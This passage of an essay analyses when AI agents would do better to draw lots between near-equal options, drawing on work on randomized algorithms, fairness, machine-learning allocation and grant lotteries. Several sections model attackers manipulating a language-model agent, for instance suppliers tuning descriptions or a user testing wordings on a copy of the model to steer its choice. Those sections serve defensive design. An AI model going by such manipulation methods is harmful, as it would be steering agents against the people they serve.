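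*a*(*g* + *x*)/2 > (1 − *a*)(*c* − 1/2)*g*

Solving for *a* gives the break-even attack rate:

*a* > (*c* − 1/2)*g* / (*cg* + *x*/2)

With *c* = 0.6, *g* = 0.02 and no unscored harm, the lottery does better than the highest-score rule if attackers interfere in more than 16.7 per cent of decisions. If *x* is 0.1, five times the gap, the break-even rate falls to about 3.2 per cent. The table shows how these rates change with the accuracy of the highest-score rule, with *g* held at 0.02.

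| Accuracy without attacks (*c*) | Break-even rate, *x* = 0 | Break-even rate, *x* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.60 | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 44.4% | 11.8% |

When *x* is 0, *g* cancels out and the break-even rate is (*c* − 1/2)/*c*. A smaller gap reduces the losses from attacks and from the lottery in the same proportion, so the objection that the gap is small doesn't settle the matter. When there is unscored harm, a smaller gap strengthens the case for a lottery. With *c* = 0.6 and *x* = 0.1, cutting *g* from 0.02 to 0.002 lowers the break-even rate from 3.2 to 0.4 per cent.

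The assumption that attacks always succeed favours the lottery. If an attack works half the time and otherwise leaves the highest-score rule as accurate as before, the break-even rate with *c* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.02 rises to 33.3 per cent without unscored harm and to 7.7 per cent with *x* = 0.1. If attacks work less than one time in six, the lottery never does better at this level of accuracy, because the attacker would get its way less than half the time under the highest-score rule.

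Some attackers push the better option. A supplier with the best product may also write the most flattering description, and the highest-score rule then selects the right product for a bad reason. Such cases raise the break-even rate too.

The model also uses the same attack rate for both methods, which is unlikely to hold for long. A small manipulation gains nothing when the lottery gives each option equal odds, so some attackers would give up, while others would manipulate enough to remove the rival option from the lottery.

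The attack rate probably varies widely between settings. In a marketplace of tools, every provider writes its own description and has a reason to improve it, so most decisions may involve an attempt at influence. In a private assistant's conversations, the rate could be far below 3 per cent, and the highest-score rule might then be better even with substantial unscored harm.

### Yudkowsky and Aaronson on randomized algorithms

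Computer scientists have proved that some randomized methods have better guarantees than fixed ones. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Yudkowsky asks whether one such proof shows that randomness improves decisions. His example is an algorithm that combines yes-or-no predictions from *n* experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, which the algorithm halves whenever that expert is wrong.

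The fixed version gives whichever answer has more weight behind it. If the best of *n* experts makes *m* mistakes, it makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*). The randomized version answers "yes" with a probability equal to the share of weight behind "yes", and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. With 16 experts and a best expert who makes 10 mistakes, the limits are about 34 mistakes for the fixed version and 19 expected mistakes for the randomized one.

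The difference comes from near ties. The fixed version does worst when slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong answer. It is then certain to make a mistake, and the correction that follows is small, because halving the weight of the wrong experts removes only about a quarter of the total. The randomized version has roughly an even chance of being right in the same situation.

Yudkowsky accepts the proof but argues that the randomized version doesn't predict any better. Suppose the adversary who chooses the questions gets a copy of the algorithm's random string. The algorithm makes its random predictions exactly as before, but the better guarantee no longer holds. He concludes that the guarantee is better because the proof assumes that the adversary can foresee the fixed version's answers but not the random ones. He therefore expects the fixed version to do better on ordinary problems,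 and one commenter who simulated independent experts found that it did.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed in the comments that randomness never helps on average if the probabilities of the inputs are known, which is the expected-value argument again. But he said that it can help a great deal in the worst case. In his example, an algorithm receives a string of *n* digits, of which exactly a quarter are 1s and the rest are 0s. The 1s are all in the left half or all in the right half, and the algorithm must determine which. A fixed method examines the digits in a predictable order, so an opponent can put 0s in the first *n*/4 places it checks and force it to check *n*/4 + 1. A method that examines digits at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a 1 each time, so it needs to check about four on average. For a string of 1,000 digits, the fixed method may have to check 251,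 while the random method still averages about four.

The average of four is taken over the algorithm's own random picks, and it holds for any string the opponent supplies. A fixed method achieves a similar average only if the strings arrive at random. This difference addresses some readers' complaint that the comparison set a worst case against an average.

Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but he wanted computer scientists to replace "worst case" with a fuller description, in which the environment is a superintelligent adversary that can read everything except the random digits. Aaronson answered that researchers consider the worst case because they can't confidently say which inputs will occur and want a method that works regardless, not because they believe the world is such an adversary.

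Much of the disagreement was about problems with no opponent, such as sorting a list. Yudkowsky and Aaronson agreed about real adversaries, which an agent faces when people try to manipulate it. Those adversaries don't have to be superintelligent. *The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay that sides with Aaronson, points out that someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing by randomizing, even if the opponent is just a better player. Similarly, a supplier that tests different descriptions and keeps the most successful one could beat a fixed rule without understanding how the agent works.

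### Agents with limited time or memory

Icard gives two reasons to randomize that hold despite the expected-value argument. First, an agent sometimes has to act before it can work out what is best. If the most promising option it knows of by then is a lottery, it should choose the lottery. Icard's kicker has no time to devise a strategy that reliably scores more than half the time, but flipping a coin guarantees half. A designer who cannot estimate the attack rate or the unscored harm is in a similar position, although a guarantee against attackers may still do more harm than good if attackers seldom appear.

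The second reason is limited memory, and it applies even without an opponent. In Icard's example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads, each with a one-in-ten chance of a hidden police officer. A ticket costs 20, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*, because each stop adds more wear to the car than the last. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. But a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow that plan. The only fixed rules left are to stop every time, which costs 28.1, or never to stop, which costs 71. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4.

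Icard also describes a machine that must decide whether a coin lands heads 99 or 90 per cent of the time, and can store only its current guess. The best fixed machine guesses 99 until it sees a tail, and then guesses 90 forever. It is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly more often than chance after 500. Giving it a 3 per cent chance of returning to 99 after each head keeps it right at least 77 per cent of the time.

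In both examples, a fixed strategy with more memory would do at least as well, but the agent cannot carry it out. Many language-model agents start each task without any record of earlier ones. A purchasing agent of this kind can't rotate its orders among five suppliers, because it doesn't know whose turn it is. A lottery spreads the orders about equally over time without any memory. This helps only if the buyer gains from spreading them, for instance by keeping several suppliers in business.

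### Private information in place of a coin

People seldom seem to toss coins in contests, and a player who expects the same result from every action has no reason to choose the particular odds that game theory recommends. In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, the economist John Harsanyi (1973) addresses both difficulties by offering a rationale for mixed strategies that doesn't require anyone to randomize. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only that player knows. In a penalty kick, the kicker's ankle may make one side a little easier today, which gives the kicker a definite reason to choose it. The choice looks random to the goalkeeper, who doesn't know about the ankle.

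In Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, each player follows a fixed rule, taking one action if a private factor is above a cut-off and another if it is below. As the variation in this factor shrinks towards zero, the frequencies of the actions approach the odds of the original mixed strategy. This works for almost every mixed-strategy equilibrium. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) adds that, under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, a player can replace a mixed strategy with a fixed one and hardly change anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others do.

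An agent might therefore do without a lottery if it knew things that attackers didn't. This works less well against manipulation than in matching pennies, because a manipulator can change the agent's scores as well as guess its choice. Suppose the assistant's private information adds an amount to the score of confidentiality that is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Confidentiality starts 0.01 behind, so to the user it has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. The warm message adds 0.04 and raises that chance to 80 per cent, so the user still has a large influence on the choice despite being unable to predict it with certainty. A lottery with equal odds would have kept the chance at 50 per cent before and after the message.

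The protection is weaker still if the attacker has a copy of the model. If the private variation comes only from the model's own calculations, such as the last decimal places of its scores, the attacker can reproduce it by running the copy on the same inputs. The attacker can then try different wordings on the copy until one gets the desired answer, and send that wording to the real agent.

Information that an attacker's copy of the model lacks may still help prevent manipulation. A supplier with the same model doesn't know the buyer's stock levels or other quotations, so it can only guess how these will affect the scores. The assistant has less of this protection because its attacker is its own user, who knows the files and earlier conversations it relies on and can give them to the copy. Neither attacker would know a random number that a separate program generated after the message arrived.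 If that number settled the choice, an attacker could use the copy to work out the odds but not the result.

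## Fairness, arbitrary choice and the case for drawing lots

Philosophers have also defended lotteries for reasons unrelated to outwitting an opponent. Their usual examples are indivisible goods that several people want, such as kidneys, school places and public offices. Some of these arguments apply equally to an agent choosing among near-equal options, while others apply only when somebody has a claim to the result.

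### When reasons run out

In *Taming Chance* (1987), the social theorist Jon Elster argues that the basic reason for drawing lots is honesty. Some decisions will be arbitrary however hard people look for reasons, and people who draw lots admit this. This holds whether the options are exactly equal, are incommensurable or would take too much effort to tell apart.

Elster's example of excessive research is a custody dispute in which the court keeps gathering evidence about which parent is fitter. The delay can harm the child more than a better decision would help. He calls this habit an "addiction to reason" and cites an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. People saw two apartments and could either take one or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. In one version, both apartments were good, but one was cheaper and the other closer to campus. In the other version, both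 were poor, but one was better in both respects. More people kept looking in the first version. They apparently cared more about avoiding a close decision than about getting a good apartment.

Elster reports a suggestion that people facing a close decision unconsciously search for a way of framing it that gives one option a definite lead, no matter which, and then choose that option. If a language model does something similar, its final scores will be far apart, and a rule that detects ties by small gaps will miss the tie. Scoring the options several times from a fresh start could expose this, because the leading option would probably change from one run to the next.

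An agent doesn't need a lottery to be honest, since it could take either option and say that it had no reason to prefer it. Elster accepts this for an individual's decisions when nobody is trying to anticipate them. He thinks reason allows a lottery in such cases but rarely if ever requires one, although a habit of drawing lots may be worth having because it saves effort.

### Picking and choosing

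In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing an option for reasons from picking one without a reason. People pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans.

Picking differs from drawing lots. Swanepoel and Corks quote the political theorist Peter Stone, who lists picking and randomizing as separate ways to decide when reasons don't settle the choice. A lottery has stated odds, whereas the result of picking depends on whatever happens to influence the agent at the time. A shopper may take the nearest can, and a language model may be influenced by the order of the options, as in the tests with identical tools.

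When the merits don't settle a choice between options, only their presentation and the agent's own quirks can decide it. An agent that merely picks one therefore leaves at least part of the decision to framing, which an attacker can control. Adding randomness to the model's output doesn't remove this influence if the wording still affects the odds.

Elster discusses a similar weakness in what he calls natural lotteries, where people let an outside event decide. Two travellers who disagree about the road might follow the next bird that flies across it. This is fair as long as neither can predict or influence the bird. But when Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian throne would go to the man whose horse neighed first at an appointed place, Darius had his horse taken there beforehand with a mare. A supplier that writes its own catalogue entry has a similar advantage. Saunders argues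 in *The equality of lotteries* (2008) that fairness can be a reason to construct an artificial lottery when people suspect a natural one of bias.

Even an artificial lottery involves some picking, because somebody must decide which option is heads and which is tails. Using another lottery to decide this would raise the same question, so Elster concludes that people have to pick at some stage. This does no harm if the coin is fair and nobody can predict the toss, because an attacker who gets confidentiality assigned to heads gains nothing.

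### Keeping reasons out of a decision

Stone himself defends lotteries, in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), because they shield a decision from reasons of every kind, which he calls their "sanitizing effect". Oliver Dowlen gives a similar account in *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), which examines choosing public officials by lot. People use their judgement to set up the lottery and to act on the result, but judgement has no influence on the draw itself, which Dowlen calls a "blind break".

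Florence chose officials by lot and gave them short terms. Elster thinks this probably made sense in a city full of distrust, where officials might otherwise have used their posts to enrich themselves or strengthen their faction. A lottery stops whoever makes the appointments from favouring friends and gives candidates no reason to bribe or threaten that person.

Other arbitrary rules could exclude favouritism too. One writer proposed choosing the tallest or most beautiful of several equally deserving patients. Elster replies that if people can change the feature a rule rewards, they will waste effort doing so. If they can't, the feature may still correlate with advantages that should not count, as height does with income. A purchasing agent that always broke ties in favour of the oldest supplier would likewise favour established firms. A lottery avoids these problems and is simple to use,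 so Elster holds that people rationally ought to use one when allocating goods among candidates if there are no grounds for preferring one of them.

Stone's argument suits framing because a lottery excludes flattery and warm wording without the agent having to recognise them. A lottery also excludes good reasons, so Stone's test, according to a review of *The Luck of the Draw*, is whether the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. A lottery among near-equal options is likely to pass, since the agent, by its own estimate, has few good reasons left to prefer one option over another. When the bad reasons come from an attacker, the break-even attack rate is one way to make this comparison.

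A lottery can also discourage useful effort. Elster argues that awarding research grants by lot would obviously change who applies if people knew how the grants were awarded, so a lottery could do harm even though peer review is costly and unreliable. In the supplier case, a firm that knows small improvements won't change its odds has less reason to make them. It still has a reason to make an improvement large enough to put it clearly ahead of its rivals, and to avoid falling so far behind that it drops out of the lottery.

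### Broome on equal and unequal claims

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome argues that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately determine when fairness requires a lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from his later theory, in which a person has a claim to a good when fairness is the reason they are owed it, for example because of need or merit. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. Giving the kidney to one overrides the other's equal claim. A lottery gives each patient a chance, which Broome regards as a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim.

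Building on work by David Wasserman, Stone rejects the part of the theory that treats a chance as compensation for not getting the kidney. If it were compensation, the losers should receive a greater chance than the winner, but nobody can give the kidney to one patient and a greater chance of getting it to another. The objection has less force if the chance is only a way of taking a patient's claim seriously before anyone knows who will lose.

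Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough. Whoever chooses must also be able to tell the losers truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way and that they could have won. An agent that always picks the first supplier in the catalogue can't truthfully tell the second supplier this.

Claims are often unequal, and Broome finds it implausible that fairness should demand equal chances for equal claims yet allow no chance for a claim that is very slightly weaker. His objection is ethical, but the same sudden drop in chances also makes the highest-score rule easy to manipulate. His solution, as *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) explains, is a weighted lottery in which each person's relative chance of winning matches the relative strength of their claim.

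Elster imagines ten kidneys and twenty patients. Ten patients are old and would live five years with a transplant, and ten are young and would live twenty. If years of life measure the strength of a claim, each old patient should have one chance in five and each young patient four in five. On average, two old and eight young patients would then receive kidneys. Elster tentatively rejects this, because two young patients go without a kidney so that two people with less need can have one. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to lotteries in even more unequal cases. In the version that Jain and colleagues discuss, one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with treatment and the other has 1 per cent, and it would be very unfair if the second won the draw.

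These objections matter less when options are near-equal. If the assistant drew lots with odds in proportion to its scores, 0.71 for candour and 0.70 for confidentiality, candour would have a 50.4 per cent chance and confidentiality 49.6 per cent. The warm message would raise confidentiality's score to 0.74, but its chance only to 51.0 per cent.

Proportional odds, however, depend on what a score of zero means. Subtracting 0.69 from both original scores changes them to 0.02 and 0.01, which makes the odds two to one even though the gap between the scores is the same. This could be a problem for an agent's scores, which may not have a natural zero as years of life do.

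Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to decide between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Fairness can also be worthless to everyone involved. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that Broome considers people with equal claims perfectly fairly treated even if none of them gets anything. A lottery between near-equal options sacrifices little good by the agent's own estimate, so the greater good is less likely to override fairness. If that estimate is wrong, the sacrifice could still be large.

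### Randomizing decisions that rely on machine learning

According to Boyle's *Organizations selecting people* (1997), a fair selection process treats all candidates who are "not measurably different" as equals. Jain and colleagues develop a similar idea for machine learning. Organizations typically score everyone and give the available places to the highest scorers. This overrides weaker claims and treats the scores as more certain than they are.

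Jain and colleagues' main example uses Swiss unemployment data. The aim is to give job training and similar help to people who would otherwise remain out of work for at least a year. Of those who received no help, 44 per cent did remain out of work that long. The researchers used three kinds of model to select the quarter of people most at risk, and on average about 63 per cent of those selected were long-term unemployed. This was better than chance, but more than a third of the places would have gone to people outside the intended group.

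They then tested lotteries limited to doubtful cases. In one, the top eighth of people received half the places outright, and the next quarter entered a weighted lottery for the rest. The share of places going to people who stayed unemployed fell by just 0.8 per cent.

Another method comes closer to using an uncertainty band because it estimates which predictions are uncertain. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the training data. People placed in the top quarter by all 11 versions received help. The rest entered a lottery with odds that depended on how many versions had placed them there, so people selected by none had no chance. The table compares this method with a lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off. It shows the percentage of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year.

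| Model | Places decided by lottery | No lottery | Lottery based on disagreement | Lottery near the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 |

Jain and colleagues suggest that the loss from a lottery may be illusory, because it can fall within the uncertainty of the predictions. The table only partly supports this. Its figures are based on people's actual outcomes, and the decision tree's results became noticeably worse. For the other two models, the loss was small enough that a modest gain in fairness could justify it.

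Jain and colleagues' argument is stronger when many organizations use the same model. They report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. If five employers interview the top quarter of one shared ranking, three quarters of the applicants get no interviews. If each employer instead drew a quarter of the applicants independently and with equal odds, only about 24 per cent would get none. Such a draw would ignore merit, so Jain and colleagues simulated a milder lottery near the cut-off. It reduced expected usefulness by about 2 per cent. With more than two decision-makers, it also reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20 per cent.

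The same thing can happen to suppliers without any manipulation. If thousands of buyers use the same purchasing agent and it underrates one supplier by 0.01, that supplier can lose every close decision. Separate draws would spread the error's effect across all the suppliers.

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood have criticized Broome's theory, arguing that people cannot work out how strong each claim is. Jain and colleagues answer that any method of allocating scarce goods faces this difficulty, including one that simply maximizes benefit. They also argue that the inconsistency of human judges is no substitute for a lottery, because prejudice can concentrate the judges' mistakes on the same groups.

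### Conflicts in which nobody has a claim

Broome's argument applies to suppliers only if the buyer owes them fair treatment. Jain and colleagues explain that the best candidate for a job has no claim to work at a company with no vacancies, but may have one when a vacancy opens. Suppliers may likewise have a claim when a public authority invites bids. Someone who asks an assistant for a weather forecast probably owes the competing weather services very little.

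The argument is harder to apply to candour and confidentiality, because these are values, and acting on one does not treat the other unfairly. The colleague may have a claim to learn about the error, and the user may have a claim to keep the draft private, but they are not competing for a single good in the way that two patients compete for a kidney.

The user may also have a right to confidentiality, for instance because the assistant promised it. Broome distinguishes claims from rights, which directly determine what someone ought to do without any comparison with other people. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to keep its promise, the user faces a 50 per cent chance of a broken promise, which the coin's fairness does not excuse. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their proposal for a similar reason. Each defendant is entitled to a judgement on their own case,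 so randomizing the verdict would be unfair.

Stone's and Elster's arguments don't depend on claims, so they can still apply to a conflict of values. A shopper who doesn't care which can of soup they take may pick either one, but that doesn't show that tossing a coin between two values is acceptable. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) describes difficult choices as typically involving serious consequences and a clash of values, and the shopper faces neither.

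### Chang on committing to an option

Ruth Chang proposes instead that the agent create a reason. Swanepoel and Corks describe her example of someone who could become either a philosopher or a trapeze artist and has found that the reasons favour neither. Chang accepts random picking between chicken and fish on a flight, but not between careers. In her view, the person can make some consideration, such as a secret love of sequins, their reason by an act of will. She calls this a voluntarist reason. People help to determine who they are by committing themselves in this way.

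Swanepoel and Corks argue that present AI cannot break a tie by willing a reason. They imagine a hiring manager with two equally good candidates who decides that one candidate's membership of a debate club will be her reason for choosing that candidate. None of the tie-breaking methods they survey involves willing a reason, which they think requires a sense of self and a wish to make sense of one's own actions.

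Their examples are mainly classifiers, which sort things into categories, but a language-model agent can do more. It could say it is committed to candour, give its reasons and follow the commitment in later cases. A survey of how classifiers break ties can't show whether the agent would then have willed a reason or merely produced text that describes one.

Even if an agent could create reasons, doing so while deciding would offer little protection against manipulation. The manager noticed the debate club because it was in the application. A candidate who knew how the manager decided could include something equally appealing, just as the user's warm message gives the assistant a consideration to adopt.

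The message would have less influence on a commitment made beforehand. Such a commitment would also make the assistant more consistent than a lottery would, though an attacker could learn it like any other fixed rule. But the person in Chang's example is deciding about their own life, whereas the assistant's commitment would affect its user and the colleague.

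## Which options enter the draw

An option that enters the lottery can win it, so the rule for entry limits how bad the result can be. The rule also gives attackers a new target, because someone who no longer gains by moving their option slightly ahead of a near-equal rival may still gain by getting a worse option admitted or the rival excluded.

### Three rules for entry

Suppose an agent scores three options at 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, each with a margin of error of 0.05 either way.

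The simplest rule admits every option within a fixed distance of the top score. If the top score is 0.80 and the distance is 0.05, the cutoff is 0.75, so the first two options enter the draw and the third doesn't.

Another rule gives each option an interval from the lowest to the highest value it could plausibly have, and admits every option whose interval overlaps that of the top option. The three intervals run from 0.75 to 0.85, from 0.71 to 0.81 and from 0.67 to 0.77, so all three options enter. When every option has the same margin of error, this rule admits any option within twice that margin of the top option, which here is 0.10. In the assistant's case, the message that raised confidentiality to 0.77 left candour 0.06 behind, which excludes candour under the fixed distance but not under the overlap rule.

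Neither limit is exactly right. If each score has a margin of error of 0.05, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the margin for the difference between two scores is 0.05 times the square root of two, or about 0.07. If one flaw in the scorer raises or lowers both scores together, the margin for the difference is smaller. A designer can avoid these assumptions by rescoring the same options under many neutral wordings and recording how much the difference varies.

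The last rule sets a minimum standard and admits every option that meets it, however far ahead the best one is. With a standard of 0.70, all three options enter, and they would still have equal odds if the first had scored 0.95. This rule suits a buyer who would accept any certified part.

Two options can each be near-equal to a third without being near-equal to each other. With a band of 0.05, a score of 0.76 is near-equal to both 0.80 and 0.72, but those two differ by 0.08. If an agent admitted any option near-equal to one already in the lottery, the option at 0.72 would get in through the one at 0.76. Ten options spaced 0.04 apart, starting at 0.80, would all get in, although the last would score only 0.44. An attacker could even add options to fill gaps in such a sequence. Admitting only options within 0.05 of the top score prevents this, but it creates an awkward boundary. The option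 at 0.76 has an even chance and the one at 0.72 has none, though the agent can't reliably tell those two apart.

### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have the most practice with such rules. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) note that reviewers often disagree, particularly about proposals near the funding line, where the money runs out. Their co-author Matthias Egger recalls in *Random selection for science funding* that a rejected applicant once sent him an angry email calling the foundation's funding a lottery. He forgot the idea until he read an article by Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who argued that US funding rates had fallen too low for ranking by peer review to be appropriate.

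Several funders now run partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weakest proposals and a random draw decides some or all of the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the two main methods and proposes a third, called MERIT.

The most common method is the threshold lottery. The funder chooses a threshold, sometimes after seeing the scores, and rejects every proposal whose whole interval lies below it. It then draws the winners from the remaining proposals with equal odds. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have adopted the threshold form.

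The Swiss National Science Foundation limits its lottery to proposals near the funding line. It tried drawing lots to break ties in a scheme for postdoctoral researchers between 2018 and 2020, then extended the practice to all its schemes, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate proposals*. The full method has these steps:

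1. Outside experts review the proposals, a panel discusses them, and its members rate them.
2. A statistical model treats each rating as the sum of the proposal's quality, the rater's usual strictness or leniency, and random noise. From this it estimates each proposal's position and an interval around the estimate.
3. If there is money for *k* proposals, the estimate of the *k*-th best becomes the provisional funding line.
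4. The foundation funds every proposal whose interval lies wholly above the line and rejects every proposal whose interval lies wholly below it.
5. It draws lots at equal odds among the proposals whose intervals contain the line, until the money runs out.

MERIT instead identifies which proposals could belong among the best *k*, given the intervals, and sets the odds to protect against the worst case. The table applies the three methods to four invented proposals competing for two grants. Each score has a margin of error of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.70.

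| Proposal | Score | Interval | Threshold lottery | Swiss method | MERIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.92 | 0.87–0.97 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| D | 0.72 | 0.67–0.77 | 50% | 0% | 33% |

The threshold lottery rejects proposal A half the time, even though A's interval lies above all the others. Goldberg and colleagues consider this unacceptable. They require a funder that accepts a proposal to also accept every proposal whose interval lies wholly above that proposal's, a rule they call ex post validity. Under this rule, an agent that takes only one action must give no chance to an option clearly worse than another.

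When there is only one place to fill and all options have the same margin of error, the Swiss method reduces to the fixed-distance rule. The top score is then the funding line, and an option enters the draw if its interval reaches that score. MERIT reduces to the overlap rule.

### MERIT's worst case

MERIT treats the choice as a game against an opponent. The funder first sets *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the probability of funding each proposal *i*, with the probabilities adding up to *k*. The opponent then picks the true ranking. It may pick any ranking in which a proposal whose interval lies wholly above another's also ranks above it. The funder's payoff is the expected number of the true top *k* that it funds, and it chooses the probabilities that make the smallest possible payoff as large as possible:

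max<sub>*p*</sub> min<sub>*σ*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> · 1{*σ*(*i*) ≤ *k*}

Here *σ*(*i*) is the rank of proposal *i*, and the last factor is 1 if that rank is *k* or better and 0 otherwise.

In the table, A comes first in every permitted ranking, but B, C or D could come second. MERIT therefore funds 1.33 of the true top two on average, whichever of the three is second. The Swiss method averages 1.5 if B or C is second but only 1 if D is, and the highest-score rule funds 2 if B is second and 1 otherwise. Guarding against errors in the estimates lowers the average quality of the two funded proposals when the estimates are right. Their average combined score is 1.72 under the highest-score rule, 1.70 under the Swiss method, 1.68 under MERIT and 1.60 under the threshold lottery.

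An agent choosing one option can simply give equal odds to every option that could be the best. If there are *m* such options, the smallest of their probabilities can't exceed 1/*m*, and equal odds reach that limit. MERIT needs a longer procedure when there are thousands of proposals and hundreds of grants. It first sets aside the proposals that are certain to be in or out of the top *k*. It then finds trial odds for the rest, looks for the permitted ranking that is worst for those odds, adds that ranking as a constraint and solves again, repeating until no ranking lowers the guarantee. Finally, it shifts probability from clearly worse proposals to clearly better ones, which can't reduce the guarantee. Goldberg and colleagues ran the whole procedure for more than 11,000 papers in under five minutes on a laptop.

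They also prove that a funder with a fully specified probability model never needs a lottery. Suppose the funder knows how likely every combination of reviews and true qualities is, and how much it values each possible ranking given those qualities. Once the reviews arrive, the model determines the expected value of every ranking. There are finitely many rankings, so at least one has the highest expected value. As in Icard's expected-value argument, no lottery can exceed that value, so the funder can pick a best ranking for each possible set of reviews.

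The Swiss foundation's model is fully specified, so if the foundation trusts it, the result implies that its lottery can't raise the expected quality of what it funds. The lottery could still be fairer or save panels' time. Goldberg and colleagues reply that funders have little reason to trust such models. Models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice, and funders seldom have a true measure of quality to check them against. Like Icard's argument, the proof doesn't cover attackers who learn the rule and respond to it.

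MERIT's intervals need not come from a probability model. A funder could use the lowest and highest marks that reviewers gave, or the range of totals under several reasonable weightings of the criteria. The second approach fits the conflict between candour and confidentiality. If the weight on honesty can be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the total ranges from 0.66 to 0.76 for telling the colleague and from 0.65 to 0.75 for telling the user first. These ranges overlap, so both options enter the draw.

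Comparing intervals, however, can hide the fact that one option beats another under every weighting. Suppose the assistant could tell the colleague either politely or rudely, and the polite version scores 0.02 higher under every weighting. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so MERIT would give both versions an equal chance. Goldberg and colleagues list a similar case among MERIT's limits, in which one reviewer has read both proposals and prefers one of them. An agent should remove any option that scores lower than another under every weighting before it compares intervals.

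### Stability and tests

A small change to one score should not transform the whole lottery. Goldberg and colleagues call a method maximally unstable if an arbitrarily small change to one proposal can switch it between giving every proposal equal odds and using no randomness.

The Swiss method fails this test. Suppose ten proposals compete for three grants. Three have intervals from 0 to 2 and estimates of 1, while the other seven have intervals that end just below 1. The funding line is 1, so the first three win outright. If the estimate for the third proposal drops to just below 1, the line drops with it. All ten intervals then contain the line, and each proposal has a 30 per cent chance. A threshold lottery can fail in the same way if its threshold depends on the scores, but MERIT never does.

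But the test applies only when at least two candidates are selected and at least two are rejected. Goldberg and colleagues exclude the selection of a single item, where they consider stability "not meaningful" because changing one proposal can change the top item entirely. An agent usually selects a single item, and MERIT then makes the kind of jump that the test is meant to rule out. Suppose five suppliers score 0.75 with a margin of error of 0.05. If the fifth raises its score to 0.849, its interval still overlaps the others, and every supplier has a 20 per cent chance of winning each order. At 0.851 only the fifth could be the best, so it wins every order.

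Under MERIT, as under the methods it is meant to replace, extra money can also lower an applicant's chance of funding. If the four proposals in the table were B, C, D and a copy of D, and their margins were 0.025, MERIT would give B and C each a one-in-two chance of a single grant. With two grants, B would be certain to win one, but C's chance would fall to one in three because the second would be drawn among C, D and the copy of D. The Swiss method does this on real data from 2020, where funding 90 proposals instead of 89 cuts some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can both achieve the best possible worst case and rule out this effect.

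The first of two tests used reviews simulated with the kind of model the Swiss foundation uses, so each proposal's true quality was known. Each method selected the top third. MERIT, the Swiss method and a fixed rule based on the model's estimates did about equally well. Choosing by raw average marks did worse, because some reviewers are stricter than others. As the proof would suggest, the simulation gave no sign that a lottery improves choices when the model is right, but MERIT's extra caution made its choices little worse.

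In worst-case calculations on real reviews from the Swiss National Science Foundation and two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, MERIT's guaranteed share of the true top *k* was up to 0.19 higher than that of the Swiss method. Because MERIT maximizes this share by design, the result shows how large the difference can be but doesn't establish that funders would choose better research.

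The table below is more useful to a designer because it shows how many candidates entered the lottery, and at what odds, when the same methods used different estimates of error.

| Candidates and source of the intervals | Swiss method: in lottery | Swiss method: chance | MERIT: in lottery | MERIT: chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss proposals, statistical model | 3.7% | 54% | 3.4% | 50% |
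| Swiss proposals, all possible values for missing marks | 26.9% | 92% | 26.9% | 75–94% |
| NeurIPS papers, leaving out one reviewer at a time | 17.9% | 34% | 16.5% | 36–94% |
| NeurIPS papers, statistical model | 27.5% | 20% | 25.7% | 16–83% |
| NeurIPS papers, adjusting for reviewers' differing priorities | 10.4% | 78% | 18.7% | 14–45% |

For the Swiss proposals, changing the source of the intervals made MERIT's lottery about eight times as large, while switching from the Swiss method to MERIT hardly changed the lottery's size. A designer's estimate of error can matter more than the choice between these methods. The statistical model used 50 per cent intervals, which by design miss the true value about half the time. None of the tests included applicants who tried to manipulate their scores, which Goldberg and colleagues leave to future work.

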